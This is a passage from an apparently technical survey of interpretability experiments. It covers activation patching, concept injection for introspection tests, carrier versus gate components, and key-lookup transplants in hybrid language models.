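Both papers build on an experiment that Lindsey (2026) ran on Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The experimenter first computes a vector that represents a concept such as bread, for example by recording the residual stream at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread". In a different prompt, the experimenter tells the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" and asks whether it detects one. While the model reads this prompt, the experimenter adds the vector to the residual stream at one layer. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, reporting an injection and naming the concept about 20 per cent of the time at a suitable layer and strength.

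Lindsey sets four conditions for calling such a report introspective. The report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, and this dependence must not run through text the model has already written. The report must also come from an internal representation of the state, not from the state turning directly into words. For example, a vector for "love" could make a model finish "I am thinking about" with "love" even if the model had not internally represented the vector as a thought. Lindsey offers only indirect evidence for this fourth condition and warns that the mechanism may be shallow.

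The task is well suited to telling carriers from gates because only the injection varies between runs. The text stays the same, so a change in the answer can't come from sentence length, topic or wording. The injected run serves as the clean run and the uninjected run as the corrupted one, although Zou and colleagues call the uninjected run "clean".

However, a single injection determines both whether a concept is present and which concept it is, or at which word it sits. Components that respond to presence and components that respond to content will therefore change together, like the two factors that copied one input in y = g × c.

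### Evidence carriers and gate features

The March experiments used Gemma3-27B, a Google model with 62 layers. The researchers injected 500 concepts at layer 37 and had another language model judge the replies. Gemma3-27B reported an injection in about 39 per cent of the trials that had one and in none of the trials that didn't. It reported the injection every time the concept was garlic, but never did so for 63 other concepts.

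Patching whole layers identified the MLP in layer 45 as important for detection. Replacing its output with its average from uninjected runs lowered detection from 39.0 to 24.2 per cent. It was also the only component whose output from an injected run significantly raised detection when patched into an uninjected run. No attention layer had much effect by itself.

To look inside the MLPs, the researchers used transcoders, which are trained imitations of an MLP like those behind attribution graphs. Each transcoder feature f writes a direction w_f to the stream. The researchers scored the features by how far they push the answer towards "Yes":

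$$\text{score}_f = (w_f \cdot u_{\text{Yes}-\text{No}}) \times \text{activation}_f$$

Here u is the direction that raises the logit of "Yes" relative to "No". The gate candidates are the 200 features with the most negative scores. Many are most active without an injection and become less active as the injection gets stronger, whether the vector points along the concept's direction or against it. On ordinary text, the top-ranked gate, feature 9959 in layer 45, is active just before an emphatic "no".

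The researchers then searched for earlier features that could switch the gates off. They required a feature's activation to rise steadily with the strength of the injection and to correlate with both detection and naming. They also required its direction to oppose the direction that the leading gates read. Hundreds of thousands of features, the evidence carriers, met these requirements.

In this paper, "ablating" a feature means returning it to its uninjected value, not setting it to zero. For a gate, that means turning it back up, so the procedure is a noising patch. The researchers also ran the denoising patch:

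| Features | Detection in injected runs | After returning the features to uninjected values | Uninjected runs with the features at injected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates (up to 200) | 39.5% | 10.1% | up to 25.1% |
| Evidence carriers (441,000) | 38.6% | 13.8% | about 10.5% |
| 200 features that most favour "Yes" | about 39% | little change | near 0% |

Both named groups carry the effect of the injection. Because the uninjected model reports nothing, the gates have a noising effect of 29 points and a denoising effect of up to 25, out of a total effect of about 39. The noising effects of the two groups add up to more than the total, which is expected if the same signal passes through one group and then the other. The features that favour "Yes" have the largest direct effects towards that answer, but changing them makes almost no difference.

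The researchers tested the link between the groups by measuring the activation of feature 9959 instead of the answer. In injected runs with six different concepts, its activation was roughly 1,700 to 2,300. Returning the evidence carriers to their uninjected values raised this to between 3,800 and 5,950. Doing the same to control features, which had only weak attribution to the gate, left the gate's activation near its original level. Returning just the top 5 per cent of carriers had a substantial effect, and two other gates showed the same pattern.

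This is good evidence that the carriers suppress the gates, but the control is not demanding. The researchers chose the carriers for their strong effect on the gate and the control features for their weak attribution to it, so a difference was likely from the start. A harder test would use features that respond just as strongly to the injection but don't point at the gate.

Carriers also suppress the gate for concepts that the model never reports. Injecting "monuments" never led to a detection, but returning its carriers to their uninjected values still raised the gate's activation, though the carriers' suppression had been too weak to change the model's answer.

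The researchers began the model's reply with a statement that it detects an injected thought, and left it to name the concept. It named the concept correctly 57.7 per cent of the time. Returning the gates to their uninjected values lowered this to 46.2 per cent, and returning the evidence carriers to theirs lowered it to 38.3 per cent. Most of the information about the concept's identity therefore reaches the answer without passing through the gates. The gates still control whether the model reports that identity, in the sense that a model that has just answered "No" would not normally go on to name a concept. The evidence carriers hold more of the identity than the gates do, and some are specific to a concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to granite.

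### Ten positions and two sets of heads

Zou and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no question with a choice among eleven answers. Their prompt listed ten words labeled 0 to 9. They injected a concept vector at one of the words or at none, and the model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". They took the answer from the logits at the first output position, so the model had no earlier text of its own to draw on and nobody had to interpret a reply. They also used letters and number words as labels, and ran each of the three label types in order and shuffled, for a total of six settings.

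The researchers tested Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Averaged over the settings, the models named the right position in 54, 44 and 66 per cent of injected trials respectively, compared with 10 per cent for guessing among the positions. The researchers kept only the 300 words that had worked best in an earlier round, so these results are for favourable concepts. Without an injection, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-12B correctly answered "none" almost 90 per cent of the time, but Llama-3.1-8B only 63 per cent.

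In the middle layers, at the last token of the prompt, trials where the model will name a position begin to differ from trials where it will answer "none". Which position it will name becomes clearly readable only later, and abruptly, within a single layer. Zou and colleagues therefore looked for two sets of heads in different layers.

For the gate heads, they searched the middle layers for 32 heads that change the rate of position reports together. A mask m gives each head a 0 or a 1, and training adjusts the mask while the model itself stays frozen. In the "gate on" direction, the experimenters start from an uninjected run and give the selected heads their outputs z from an injected run:

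$$z^{\text{on}} = z^{\text{uninjected}} + m\,\big(z^{\text{injected}} - z^{\text{uninjected}}\big)$$

One search trains masks to make the model more likely to answer with a position than with "none". The other, called "gate off", starts from an injected run, restores uninjected outputs and trains masks to make "none" the more likely answer. The two searches produced different sets of 32 heads with 16 to 18 in common, so "gate heads" refers to two overlapping groups.

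Zou and colleagues tried several sizes, and 32 was the smallest at which the selected heads beat random heads from the same layers in both directions and in all three models. This may help explain why no attention head or layer appeared critical in the March experiments, which examined them one at a time. The tasks also differ. To report a position, the model has to move information from one of ten words to the end of the prompt, which only attention can do.

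The router heads were easier to find. Zou and colleagues added noise to one head at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. It fell noticeably more for one head in Llama-3.1-8B and two in each of the other models, all in the layer where the position becomes readable.

An injection makes the router heads attend to the token just after the affected word. When Zou and colleagues forced this attention onto the token after a different word, the models most often gave that word's label, doing so in 63 per cent of trials for Qwen3-4B, 70 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and 36 per cent for Gemma-3-12B. Nothing was injected at the new word, so its label must have been available there already. The injected position therefore affects the answer mainly through the router heads' attention weights, while their values supply the label. Gemma-3-12B still named the original position in 28 per cent of trials,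 so some of its information about position probably bypasses the router heads.

### Crossing two injections

Patching between an injected and an uninjected run can't separate information about whether there is an injection from information about where it is. When the injection is at word 3, the gate heads' outputs might encode only that there is an injection, or they might also encode its position. The same is true of the router heads.

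Crossed patching solves this by taking the two sets of outputs from different injections:

1. Inject the concept at position i and save the gate heads' outputs.
2. Inject it at a different position, j, and save the router heads' outputs.
3. Run the model without an injection. Insert both sets of saved outputs at the last token of the prompt, and let later layers compute as usual.
4. Record the answer, and repeat for all 90 ordered pairs of different positions.

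Both sets of heads are now in a state that an injection produced, so both states indicate that an injection is present, but they indicate different positions. The model should name i if the position in its answer comes from the gate heads, and j if it comes from the router heads. No single injection could create this combination, because it would put both sets of heads in the state for the same position.

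The table gives the share of trials that ended in each answer:

| Answer | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| i, from the gate heads' run | 2.9% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| j, from the router heads' run | 38.0% | 37.8% | 40.1% |
| Any of the other eight positions | about 9% | about 33% | about 16% |
| "None" | about 50% | about 26% | about 39% |

The models named j, the router heads' position, at least eight times as often as i, the gate heads' position. They named j more often than i in all 18 combinations of model and label setting, although Zou and colleagues had selected the heads using ordered digits alone. Llama-3.1-8B named i slightly less often than the average uninvolved position, so its gate heads seem to carry no information about position. Qwen3-4B named i more than twice as often as an uninvolved position, which suggests that its gate heads carry a little.

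The router heads only partly explain which position a model names. More than 40 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's position reports named neither i nor j. When the labels were shuffled number words, the model chose one of the eight uninvolved positions in about two thirds of all trials and j in only 21 per cent. The test also favours the router heads because it starts from a run without an injection, so no other component contributes a competing position.

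### Carriers of presence, gates of position

Zou and colleagues chose the gate heads because they change the report rate. The heads also change it with new words and concepts, which shows that the selection generalises but not that the heads gate anything. The selection also made the crossed result more likely. While training the "gate on" mask, the researchers locked the router heads' attention onto the right position, so including a head that supplied the position helped little. They did this to find heads that affect whether the model reports a position, not which position it reports.

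A better test of the label uses all four combinations of injected and uninjected outputs. The table shows how often each model reported any position when the rest of the run was uninjected:

| Gate heads' outputs | Router heads' outputs | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninjected | Uninjected | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| Uninjected | Injected | 14.1% | 42.7% | 9.8% |
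| Injected | Uninjected | 36.2% | 67.7% | 42.7% |
| Injected | Injected | 50.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |

Injected outputs from the gate heads alone raise the rate by 26 points in Qwen3-4B and by about 30 in the other two models. The gate heads are therefore carriers when an injection is compared with no injection.

If the gate heads gate the position, the router heads' position should affect the answer more in one gate-head state than in the other. With the gate heads uninjected, Qwen3-4B names any position in 14.1 per cent of trials, so it can't name the router heads' position more often than that. With the gate heads injected, it named the router heads' position in 38.0 per cent of the crossed trials. For Gemma-3-12B, the figures are at most 9.8 per cent uninjected and 40.1 per cent injected. In these two models, the router heads' position has much more effect on the answer when the gate heads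 are injected, even though the gate heads themselves transmit little or nothing about the position.

The argument fails for Llama-3.1-8B. Its upper limit of 42.7 per cent is higher than the 37.8 per cent in the crossed test, because its answers so often name a position without any injection. The report rates also show no clear interaction in this model. Injecting both sets raises its rate by 0.5 points more than the sum of the two separate changes, compared with 21 points in Gemma-3-12B and 11 in Qwen3-4B. The uninjected rates come from only 180 prompts per model, so each of these estimates could be off by several points.

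The router heads affect the report rate too. When the gate heads are already injected, adding the router heads' injected outputs raises the rate by another 14, 6 and 19 points, in the order of the table. Zou and colleagues accept that both groups influence whether a model reports anything, and say the division reflects each group's main contribution. Some of the gate heads' effect runs through the router heads. In Gemma-3-12B, the injected gate outputs raise the rate to 62.6 per cent when the router heads can respond to them, and to 42.7 per cent when the experimenters hold the router heads at their uninjected outputs.

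The results were similar when the experiment started from an injected run. In Qwen3-4B, returning the gate heads to their uninjected outputs raised the share of "none" answers from 38 to 82 per cent. Supplying the router heads' injected outputs as well lowered it only to 76 per cent. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 25 to 61 per cent with the first change and fell to 54 per cent with the second. In Gemma-3-12B, it rose from 24 to 81 per cent and fell to 74 per cent.

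Zou and colleagues also traced how the injection reaches the gate heads. On ordered digits, removing the part of the heads' response that comes from changed values cut Gemma-3-12B's accuracy from 83.7 to 13.9 per cent. This part included any effect of values and attention weights changing together. Removing the part that comes from changed attention weights lowered accuracy only to 74.1 per cent. Qwen3-4B gave similar results. The heads in these two models mostly pass on altered content, as a carrier of presence would. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing both parts lowered accuracy only from 69.3 to 49.8 per cent, so much of the injection's effect takes some other route.

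Whether the gate heads count as gates may also depend on what is measured. If they only lowered the logit of "none" by a fixed amount, the router heads' position would show up in more answers even though the router heads' effect on the logits had not changed. The gate heads would then look like a gate in the answer counts that Zou and colleagues report, but would only add an offset to the logits. Comparing the logits of labels i and j with the gate heads in each state would settle this. The same doubt applies to the gate features in Gemma3-27B, since the researchers selected them for pushing directly towards "No".

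### Transcoders, judges and anomalies

Zou and colleagues object to the March account because a transcoder only approximates the MLP it imitates, so its features may not be parts of the model's own computation. They also distrust using a language model to judge free-form replies and selecting components by thresholding attribution scores.

The objection to transcoders only weakly undermines the patching results. The March researchers kept the model's own MLPs and added a correction to their outputs, so the fall in detection happened in the real network. The finding that the MLP in layer 45 matters doesn't depend on a transcoder. It remains uncertain whether the 200 features are natural units or just useful directions within a larger mechanism. Scoring a forced choice removes the need for a judge, but the drawback is that heads that matter when a model picks one of eleven labels may not matter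 in open conversation. Zou and colleagues leave that question to future work.

Another objection is that injecting a vector may just make a model more inclined to say "yes". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites an experiment by Victor Godet in which injection shifted the answer by a similar amount for control questions, such as whether the model believes that 1 + 1 = 3. A component that carried this bias would look like a carrier of detection in a patching experiment. The position task is much less exposed to this problem, because none of its answers is "yes" and an inclination to agree would not favour the correct one of the ten positions.

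In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise a harder objection. When every trial is either normal or injected, "my activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so the model could be reporting either. This shared-input problem is in the task itself, and finding the components that carry the signal does not show which of the two it represents.

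To separate them, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt pushes the model towards a concept without anyone editing its activations. Four open-weight models often classified these trials as injections, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports reflect a general sensitivity to anomalies.

Zou and colleagues accept the description as part of their reply. They argue that, under Lindsey's conditions, detecting an anomaly can count as introspection if the anomaly is internal and does not translate directly into an answer. They cite the "gate off" result as evidence on the second point, since the models usually answered "none" even when the router heads supplied a position.

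They also ran two controls. In one, they replaced a listed word with the concept word and injected nothing. The models picked out the replacement in at most 11 per cent of trials, so an odd word in the list does not explain the main results. This control is a weaker test than the gaslight condition, where the whole prompt pushes the model towards the concept. Patching the gate heads' outputs from a gaslight run into an ordinary run would show more directly whether they carry the injection or any anomaly.

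In the other control, the researchers injected random directions of the same size as the concept vectors. Qwen3-4B located these in 0.8 per cent of trials, Llama-3.1-8B in 6.7 per cent and Gemma-3-12B in none. The models reported positions about as often as with no injection, or less. This rules out a detector that responds to any sufficiently large disturbance. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the researchers had screened the concepts for success but not the random directions. On 100 poorly performing concepts, Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 1.7 per cent, slightly above its result for random directions. The other two models still scored about 20 per cent on such concepts, so screening can't explain the whole difference for them.

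Singh and colleagues say that passing their gaslight test would not be enough. They also want evidence that the model represents its own state as a state, and they mention *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* as a first step towards finding it. Their counterexample is a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed some size. The control with random directions counts against this rule, but a rule that responded only to meaningful directions would pass it. Such a rule could also feed its result through gate heads and router heads.

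## Testing a carrier by moving its state or holding it fixed, 2025–2026

If a component carries an effect, moving its state into another run should transfer the effect, and holding its state fixed should keep the effect from reaching the output. The denoising effect measures the first property, and the noising effect measures the second, since it equals the amount blocked by holding the component at its corrupted value while the input changes.

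A gate can pass both tests if the contrast changes its state, as changing the instruction did to the switch in the parcel example. An experimenter can find out what a state transmits by moving it into a prompt where each thing it might carry would lead to a different answer. Zou and colleagues did this by crossing gate heads and router heads from different injections.

### Following a key from one story to another

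*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) applied this idea to hybrid language models, which replace most attention layers with recurrent layers. A recurrent layer keeps a running memory of the text instead of looking back at each earlier position. The models had to answer questions such as "Where is the ball?" given that the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden. The question doesn't mention Alice, so the model must first work out her name and then use it as a key to find the place.

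Kale and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last token of one prompt, the donor, into the same layer of another, the recipient. In the donor story, the ball belongs to Alice, and line 14 places her in the office. In the recipient story, Alice is in the garden, line 14 places Bob in the kitchen, Carol is in the hall, and the question is about a pen in the bedroom. (Most of the real prompts use codes and numbers instead of these names and places.) The copied state should move the model's output towards "office" if it contains a finished answer, "garden" if it contains the key "Alice", and "kitchen" if it contains a pointer to line 14. None of these possibilities predicts "hall", so it serves as the baseline.

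In Nemotron-H, an NVIDIA model with 8 billion parameters, inserting the state just before the last attention layer raised the logit of the key's place by 1.13 more than the baseline and that of the line's place by 0.36 more. The state therefore mostly transmits the key. It carries the effect of the donor's question and determines which of the recipient's places reaches the answer, but it does not contain that place.

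### Eight heads, injected and clamped

The last attention layer has 32 heads. Kale and colleagues used activation patching on separate examples to choose eight that seemed to do the lookup, then tested them in three steps:

1. Transplant the donor's state into the recipient and record how each head's output changes.
2. Run the recipient again without the transplant, and inject only the changes recorded for the eight heads.
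3. Repeat the transplant, but clamp the eight heads to the outputs they have in the unmodified recipient.

The table shows how much more the predicted place rises, in logits, than the average of two other places in the recipient for Nemotron-H. The experimenters varied where people are in the recipient story in the first column and the donor's key in the second.

| Intervention | Recipient's places varied | Donor's key varied |
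|---|---|---|
| Whole state transplanted | 1.48 | 1.14 |
| Changes of the eight heads injected | 1.46 | 1.18 |
| Changes of the other 24 heads injected | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Changes of the eight lowest-ranked heads injected | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| Whole state transplanted, eight heads clamped | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Whole state transplanted, all 32 heads clamped | 0.01 | −0.10 |

The eight heads meet both criteria. Injecting their changes nearly reproduces the effect of the transplant, and holding the heads fixed removes 84 per cent of that effect in one column and 92 per cent in the other. They also outperform every random set of eight heads that Kale and colleagues tried.

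These heads look up a place in the recipient's story and pass it on. When Kale and colleagues kept the transplant but set all 32 heads to their outputs from the donor prompt, the effects fell to 0.10 and −0.61. Those outputs came from a lookup in the donor's story, where Alice is in the office.

The results vary between models. In Granite-H, an IBM hybrid, injecting the top eight heads reproduces only 69 to 75 per cent of the effect, because more heads take part. In Nemotron-3 Nano, injecting the top eight reproduces 93 to 96 per cent, but clamping every head in the layer still leaves 36 to 39 per cent of the effect. A clamp blocks only the routes through the clamped components, and Nano has a later attention layer that can use the same key.

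### Refilling a clamped component

If clamping removes an effect, it may have disabled either a carrier or a gate. Kale and colleagues distinguished the two by clamping a pair of layers and then refilling them with states from different donors.

For this experiment, they inserted the donor's state after Nemotron-H's last attention layer, where only recurrent layers remain to look up the place. The key still had an effect of 0.418 logits. Clamping recurrent layers 42 and 44 reduced it to 0.111. They then replaced these two layers' outputs with their outputs under another donor. The effect returned to 0.406 when that donor had the same key but a different answer, and was −0.041 when it had a different key but the same answer.

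Only the refill with the matching key restored the effect, so the two layers must transmit something specific to the key. A gate that only enabled lookups would have been open under both donors, so either refill should have restored the effect. A second set of prompts with new wording gave the same pattern, although the starting effect was only 0.126.

### Why frozen heads need control heads

Clamping can also show which components an effect doesn't pass through. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) used AION-1, a transformer for astronomical data, to estimate a galaxy's redshift, which measures how far the expansion of the universe has stretched its light and indicates its distance. Predictions from brightness measurements alone explained 86.9 per cent of the variation in redshift (R²), and adding images raised this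 to 93.1 per cent.

Most of this gain depends on one attention head in the first block, Head 3. Setting its output to zero lowered R² by 0.052, while doing the same to any other head in the block lowered it by no more than 0.003. For the dustiest fifth of galaxies, R² fell from 0.863 to 0.754, slightly below the 0.774 that the model reaches without images.

Zhang and colleagues then asked whether Head 3 works through later heads. They screened the model's other blocks and picked four heads as the likeliest candidates. They removed Head 3 again while freezing these four at their normal outputs, so that the damage could not spread through them. Write L for the loss of R² when they removed Head 3, and L_frozen for the loss when they also froze the later heads. The mediated fraction is

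$$M = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{frozen}}}{L}$$

The measure is 1 if freezing prevents all the damage and 0 if freezing prevents none. For the dustiest galaxies, it was 0.030, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.006 to 0.064.

This number is hard to judge on its own, because freezing heads can alter the prediction even if they mediate nothing. A frozen head keeps its normal output while everything around it has changed, a combination that no ordinary input produces. To measure this disturbance, Zhang and colleagues froze four other heads in the same blocks as a control. The mediated fraction was −0.041 (interval −0.051 to −0.032), meaning that freezing these heads made the damage about 4 per cent worse.

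The right comparison is therefore with −0.041 rather than zero. The two intervals do not overlap, so the four candidates may mediate a little of Head 3's effect, perhaps 7 per cent if the disturbance is the same for the candidates and the controls. It may not be the same, because Zhang and colleagues chose the heads with the smallest predicted effects as controls. Either way, most of Head 3's effect takes another route, possibly through MLPs, through many heads that each contribute a little, or directly along the residual stream.

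Path patching gave a consistent result. Cutting the connection from Head 3 to any one candidate accounted for at most 7 per cent of Head 3's effect, compared with at most 0.2 per cent for control heads. Yet the cuts changed the candidates' outputs by roughly the size of the outputs themselves, so a later head can depend heavily on Head 3 without passing on much that matters for redshift.

The role of Head 3 is still unknown. When the other eleven heads in its block gave only average outputs, R² was still 0.928. Yet adding Head 3's output to what the model computes from brightness alone closed only 5 per cent of the gap between linear probes with and without images. (A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a quantity from activations.) Head 3 might be a gate that lets later layers use image information from the bypass, or a carrier whose content the probes cannot read.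 A further test would replace Head 3's output with its output for a galaxy at a different redshift and check whether the prediction moves towards that redshift.

Controls are just as important when an experimenter moves a state. Kale and colleagues exchanged the outputs of three recurrent layers in Nemotron-H between two donor runs, one with the key Alice and the other with the key Bob. The exchange produced 31 per cent of the lookup that a full transplant from the Bob run would produce. Exchanging three control layers that seemed to contribute little produced 26 per cent. Measuring only this new effect would have missed the difference between the two groups, which was in how much of Alice's lookup remained. After exchanging the selected layers, 10 per cent remained, compared with 72 per cent after exchanging the controls.

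### One prompt's question, another prompt's story

In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) moved a state between prompts on a much larger scale. They built 15 sets of retrieval tasks, in which a model has to use a given context to answer a request, and tested 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters.

Suppose the donor prompt contains a story set in Valencia and a question about the city, while the recipient prompt contains a story about Bob in Paris and a question about the main character. The experimenter copies the residual stream at the last token from the donor into the recipient. In Pythia-2.8b, copying it at an early layer leaves the output as "Bob", and copying it at a late layer changes the output to the donor's answer, "Valencia". Copying it around layers 15 and 16 produces "Paris", which is the answer to the donor's question when applied to the recipient's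 story. The model answers these recombined questions as accurately as it normally answers such questions.

Neither original run would have given this answer, so the copied state must contain the question and not the answer. Variengien and Winsor call the effect request patching. They tested 106 combinations of model and task in which the model normally answered well. In 98 of them, the model gave the combined answer at least 70 per cent of the probability it normally gives a correct answer. Patching worked even when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the state doesn't depend on the question's position.

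To check that the patch hadn't activated a pathway the model doesn't normally use, Variengien and Winsor wrote a prompt that contained both the donor's question and the recipient's story. The attention patterns and direct effects of the late components differed by less than 12 per cent between this prompt and the patched run.

They also used request patching to protect a model from distracting instructions. They took the state from one trusted prompt that asked for the city and inserted it into prompts where added text led the model to name a different city. Accuracy rose from 15.5 to 97.5 per cent in Pythia-12b and from 0 to 70.5 per cent in Pythia-410m, each against the distractor that affected it most. The method doesn't require knowing the right answers, but it only restores the question and cannot ensure that the model reads the story correctly.

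Request patching moves the whole stream at one position, so it does not identify which components put the question there. Moving the state of a single attention head is a much harder test.

### Necessary, readable and repairable, but not transferable

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, compared four kinds of evidence for a head's role: ablating the head damages a task, a probe can read task information from its activation, restoring its activation in the same prompt repairs the damage, and moving its activation into a different prompt makes the model carry out the donor prompt's computation.

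The experiments used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, and five kinds of problem: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Quirke set attention heads to zero and selected those whose removal harmed performance on one kind of problem much more than on the others.

Clock times in Qwen looked like a promising case. Ablating the top five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, dividing its probability by about 6.5. The largest loss on any other kind of problem was 0.486 nats. Restoring the activation of the leading head, which is in the first layer, repaired 82% of the ablation damage when done at the prompt's positions, but only 6% at the answer's positions. The model therefore depends on this head while it processes the problem.

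Quirke then took the head's state from a prompt that asked the model to add times and inserted it into one that asked it to subtract them. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209 nats. It rose more, by 1.338 nats, in a control where the inserted state came from a prompt that asked for the same computation as the recipient and so could not have carried an instruction to switch to addition. Other candidate answers rose as well, so the patch seems to have moved something general about the prompt rather than an instruction to add.

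Other heads had passed the first three tests too, and none passed the fourth:

| Model and problems | Head | Damage repaired at the prompt's positions | Change in the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | Layer 0, head 0 | 0.82 | 1.209 (control: 1.338) |
| Llama, digits | Layer 0, head 5 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | Layer 8, head 11 | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparisons | Layer 6, head 4 | 1.04 | −0.02 |
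| Mistral, dates | Layer 25, head 12 | 1.02 | 0.001 |

Quirke ran the full transfer test with matched controls in only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type. Each problem type had only 25 problems with fixed wording, and most of the transfer results for heads have no confidence intervals.

### Could the test have found a carrier?

A string of negative results means little unless the test can detect a carrier that exists. Quirke therefore tried two positive controls.

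The first used a function vector, a direction in a model's activations that represents a task and can be reused in new prompts. Todd, Li and colleagues described such vectors in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024). Quirke computed one from worked examples of a comparison task. Adding it to prompts that did not specify what to do raised Qwen's success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, adding the same vector left the success rate at zero.

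The second control was a small transformer that Quirke trained three times to add and subtract numbers, keeping only the last digit. In one run, the model stored the requested operation compactly in the residual stream. Adding a direction for the other operation there made the model switch operations in 94 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for the strongest control direction of the same size. The other two runs formed no such state, so they provide no evidence about whether the test would detect one.

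Neither control matches the main experiment, an attempt to override an explicit instruction in a large model by changing its attention heads. The function vector worked only without a competing instruction, and the small model's carrier was a direction in the residual stream. Quirke therefore does not conclude that there is no transferable state.

### Why failure to transfer does not identify a gate

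A head that fails the transfer test might be a gate, or it might be one of several carriers, none of which can transfer the effect alone. Suppose three heads each hold +1 for addition and −1 for subtraction, and the model adds if the sum is positive. On a subtraction prompt the sum is −3. Ablating one head weakens it to −2, restoring the head repairs the damage, and a probe can read the operation from any of the three. But moving in one head's state from an addition prompt changes the sum only to −1, so the model still subtracts. Moving in two changes it to +1, and the model adds.

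A head could also carry information that the two prompts share. For example, the leading head in Qwen might transmit the fact that the problem concerns clock times. Losing that fact would harm the answer, but patching between addition and subtraction prompts would leave it unchanged. Detecting it would require a contrast between clock times and ordinary numbers.

The patch could also fail because the recipient's residual stream still contains the word that asks for subtraction, which later layers can read without going through the patched head. Quirke's test also doesn't check whether the head's state changes the effect of another signal, as a gate's state would.

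### Readable steps that the output does not use

Mathematics makes it easier to say in advance what a carrier should contain. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to find a digit of a number N written in base B. The position D counts from the right, starting at 0, and the answer is

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. In base 16, for instance, 255 has the digits 15 and 15.

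The formula suggests that the model might first compute Bᴰ, then N/Bᴰ, and then the digit. Consistent with this, linear probes on the activations at the position of D in the prompt recovered Bᴰ almost perfectly and N/Bᴰ with an R² of 0.96. However, probes could already recover much of this information from the networks before training.

Darade and Thorat patched the keys and values that the output positions read at that position to test what the output receives from it. If the output used N/Bᴰ, patching should produce the donor's answer whenever N, B or D differed. The models kept the recipient's answer every time when only N or only B differed, but gave the donor's answer in 99.84 per cent of cases when only D differed. This route therefore carries D, even though the state at its source also contains information about N and B.

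D is also a gate for N. Changing N from 255 to 254 changes its last base-16 digit from 15 to 14 but leaves the first digit at 15, so the change reaches the answer only if D selects the last digit.

A search for the attention connections that the models need suggested that N, B and D travel mostly by separate routes and meet at the output. With only the connections it kept, the models reached 93.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 99.83 per cent for the full models, so those connections leave out some of the computation.

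### Roles that change with the prompt or the model

A component that is a carrier on one prompt may not be one on a similar prompt. Variengien and Winsor found heads in Pythia-2.8b that write the name of the story's city to the output only if it is a particular city, such as Cusco. Request patching works across many stories, but the heads that act on the request differ from one story to the next.

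A stable representation also does not guarantee a causal role. In *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson found that the heads that cause a model's answer are largely different from those that encode a concept the same way across formats. A researcher who looks for heads with the same activity in every format may therefore miss the heads that cause the answer. A head that causes the answer may also fail a transfer test only because the donor has a different format.

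Models also differ in how much the lookup depends on a single layer. In Granite-H, exchanging the output of one recurrent layer leaves only 18 per cent of the original key's lookup. In Nemotron-H, exchanging the most important of the layers that Kale and colleagues tested individually leaves 78 per cent.

Even closely related models can respond differently to the same kind of edit. Kale and colleagues edited the memory of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer to place Alice in the kitchen instead of the garden. In Nemotron-H, this multiplied the odds of "kitchen" against "garden" by 2.7, while swapping two places that the question did not ask about changed the odds by a factor of only 1.06. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 also responded to the edit, but Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, the larger model from which NVIDIA derived it, did not.

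Darade and Thorat's small transformers were more consistent. The search found 18 connections across three models trained from different random starting values, and 17 of them appeared in all three models. These models shared an architecture and a single narrow task, unlike the hybrid models.
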